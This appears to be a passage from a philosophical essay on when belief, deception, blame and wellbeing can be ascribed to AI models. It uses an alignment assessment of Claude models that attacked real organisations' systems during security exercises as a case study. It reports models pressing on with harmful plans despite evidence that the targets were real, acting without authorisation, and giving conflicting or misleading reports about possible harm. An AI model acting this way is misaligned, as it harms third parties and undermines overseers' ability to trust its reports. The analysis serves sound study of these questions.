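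The inference "The agent is in state S, so it will probably look for files under /home" is justified if tests have connected S with the agent's choice of commands. Those tests don't justify "The agent is in state S, so it was surprised when apt-get failed", because the criterion doesn't cover surprise.

The test is compatible with the earlier point that a label such as "state 4127" suggests no predictions, because the test uses the label only to check predictions already made. The engineer made them by thinking of the state as a belief and asking what else the agent would do if it took itself to be on Linux. The neutral label then helps the engineer decide which of the answers the evidence supports.

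Some conclusions that matter more than file paths also depend on what a system believes:

| Conclusion | What is left with a neutral label | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The model lied | Its statement conflicts with state S | S is what the model takes to be true, and it made the statement in order to mislead |
| The model deceived the user | The user has a false belief because of the model's statement | The model makes such statements because they have this effect |
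| The model is to blame | It did something harmful while in state S | It can respond to moral reasons, and S doesn't excuse it |
| The model is worse off | Something it was working towards didn't happen | It desired this, and unsatisfied desires are bad for it |

Suppose again that an agent reports a successful backup while a probe classifies "The backup succeeded" as false. If the probed state also affects whether the agent keeps a second copy, the customer has a good reason to check the files, even without deciding whether the agent lied.

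The deflationary use still leaves room for some deception, because a deceiver need not believe anything. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps, and birds avoid them. Biologists can call this deception without supposing that a hoverfly has beliefs, because the false belief, or whatever birds have instead of beliefs, is the bird's. Similarly, a model's reports of success deceive people if training favoured those reports because they fooled the raters. An investigator can look for this kind of deception without any theory of what the model believes. Lying is different, since the speaker must take something other than what they say to be true.

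### What the models in Anthropic's tests took to be true

In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a claim about belief that would have failed this test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models took harmful actions on real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that this claim had been too strong, because its only evidence for the belief was what the models had written.

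Restated with a neutral label, the July claim is that Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. It doesn't follow that Claude acted for this reason, or that it would have stopped if it had recognised the targets were real.

Anthropic then looked for other evidence, mainly about Claude Mythos 5, whose case worried it most. Researchers took the evidence the model had seen during the incident and showed it to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. So the same weights gave very different verdicts, depending on what the model had already done and written.

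Researchers also replayed the point at which the model committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs that the surroundings were real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from following the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

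These results are evidence against the claim that Mythos 5 acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, since what it wrote about the simulation changed while its actions stayed the same. They don't show that it secretly knew the truth. It may have given some credence to the targets being real but would have stopped only if nearly certain, which would be a very high threshold in Smolin and Wilder's model. Or it may have had no settled view and carried on with what it had begun. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need independent evidence of how much Mythos 5 cared about avoiding harm.

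Readings of the model's activations don't settle the matter. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. The tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

One of Anthropic's own inferences looks doubtful without the word "belief". Researchers paused the model and asked about possible harm. When it answered that there was some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing, and in 56% of cases it withdrew that answer and said that everything was simulated. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the two answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. With neutral labels, the result is only that the model gave two conflicting answers. This shows dishonesty only if the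 model held the same belief through both questions. The second question might have changed the model's view, or the model might never have had a definite one. This is a real possibility, because in Tran's experiments asking again moved a model's stated confidence one way and its token probabilities the other.

Another result is better evidence that the model was withholding something. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told the answers were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Whether an answer is private has no bearing on whether a target is real, so a change in the model's belief about the target is unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference is not large, as Anthropic notes, and the model could have learned from its training text that people confess more in private.

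Talk of belief fits Claude Opus 4.7 better. It attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. In its reasoning, it described the company's website as real. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. In replays, further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model continued (67% of the time instead of 69%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, most of which was only reading, and an explicit prohibition reduced it to zero.

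The hypothesis that the model took itself to be authorised predicts this pattern. The same prediction follows if, instead of calling this a belief, we say only that the model is in a state that responds to evidence about permission and affects whether it continues. A rival explanation is that a model trained to obey notices might stop at one whatever it had believed before. When researchers asked who had granted the permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none, so if it had believed it was authorised, it gave up that belief at the first serious question.

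### Blame

We would excuse a nurse who gave a patient the wrong pills because someone had switched the labels, but condemn one who knew about the switch. People may be inclined to judge Mythos 5 the same way, based on whether it believed that the targets were simulated.

A neutral label removes both conclusions. It leaves the finding that evidence of real targets changed the model's words much more than its actions. That is a good reason not to rely on the model's expressed doubts as a safeguard, and to look for the cause in its training. Anthropic calls its models reckless, but defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when doing so could cause harm. This definition doesn't refer to belief, so the description passes the test. In ordinary use, though, "reckless" usually describes someone who knows there is a risk and ignores it, so a reader who takes the word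 that way again attributes a belief to the model.

Blaming a model would also require it to be the kind of thing that can be blamed. Cappelen and Dever mention the view that acting for moral reasons depends on being open to sanctions, and that sanctions require someone they can harm. If so, we would have to settle whether anything is good or bad for a model before we could settle whether it is blameworthy. People's responsibility is easier to assess. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and whoever was responsible for cutting them off had that responsibility whatever the models believed.

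### Wellbeing

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that things may already go well or badly for some AI systems. Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with files recording its observations, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent's files included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all the other residents, asked them what they would like to do and used their answers in its plans.

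Many dispositionalists would say that this agent has beliefs and desires, because it acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. According to one leading theory of wellbeing, a being's life goes better to the extent that its desires are satisfied. Together, these views imply that cancelling the party would be bad for the agent, even if it felt nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty alone should make people reconsider how they treat such systems.

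In neutral terms, a sentence in the agent's files caused it to send invitations, and the party didn't happen. This doesn't yet show that anything bad happened to the agent. For that, one has to show that the agent's state is really a desire, and that unsatisfied desires are bad for their owner even without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for both, so their conclusion doesn't depend on an ambiguous word. But someone who has shown only that an agent has quasi-desires can't draw the same conclusion. ELIZA arguably quasi-desired to know more about its users, but few people would feel sorry for it when a user ended the conversation.

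Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that by default we should assume its life would go less well if someone trained it on misinformation. One of their replies to the objection that desire requires pleasure is that, if it does, and models have desires, then models have pleasure. A sceptic can agree that desire requires pleasure and conclude that models have no desires, because they feel no pleasure. Someone who uses "desire" in a deflationary sense cannot make either argument, because a criterion for desire that leaves out pleasure gives no reason to expect pleasure or rule it out.
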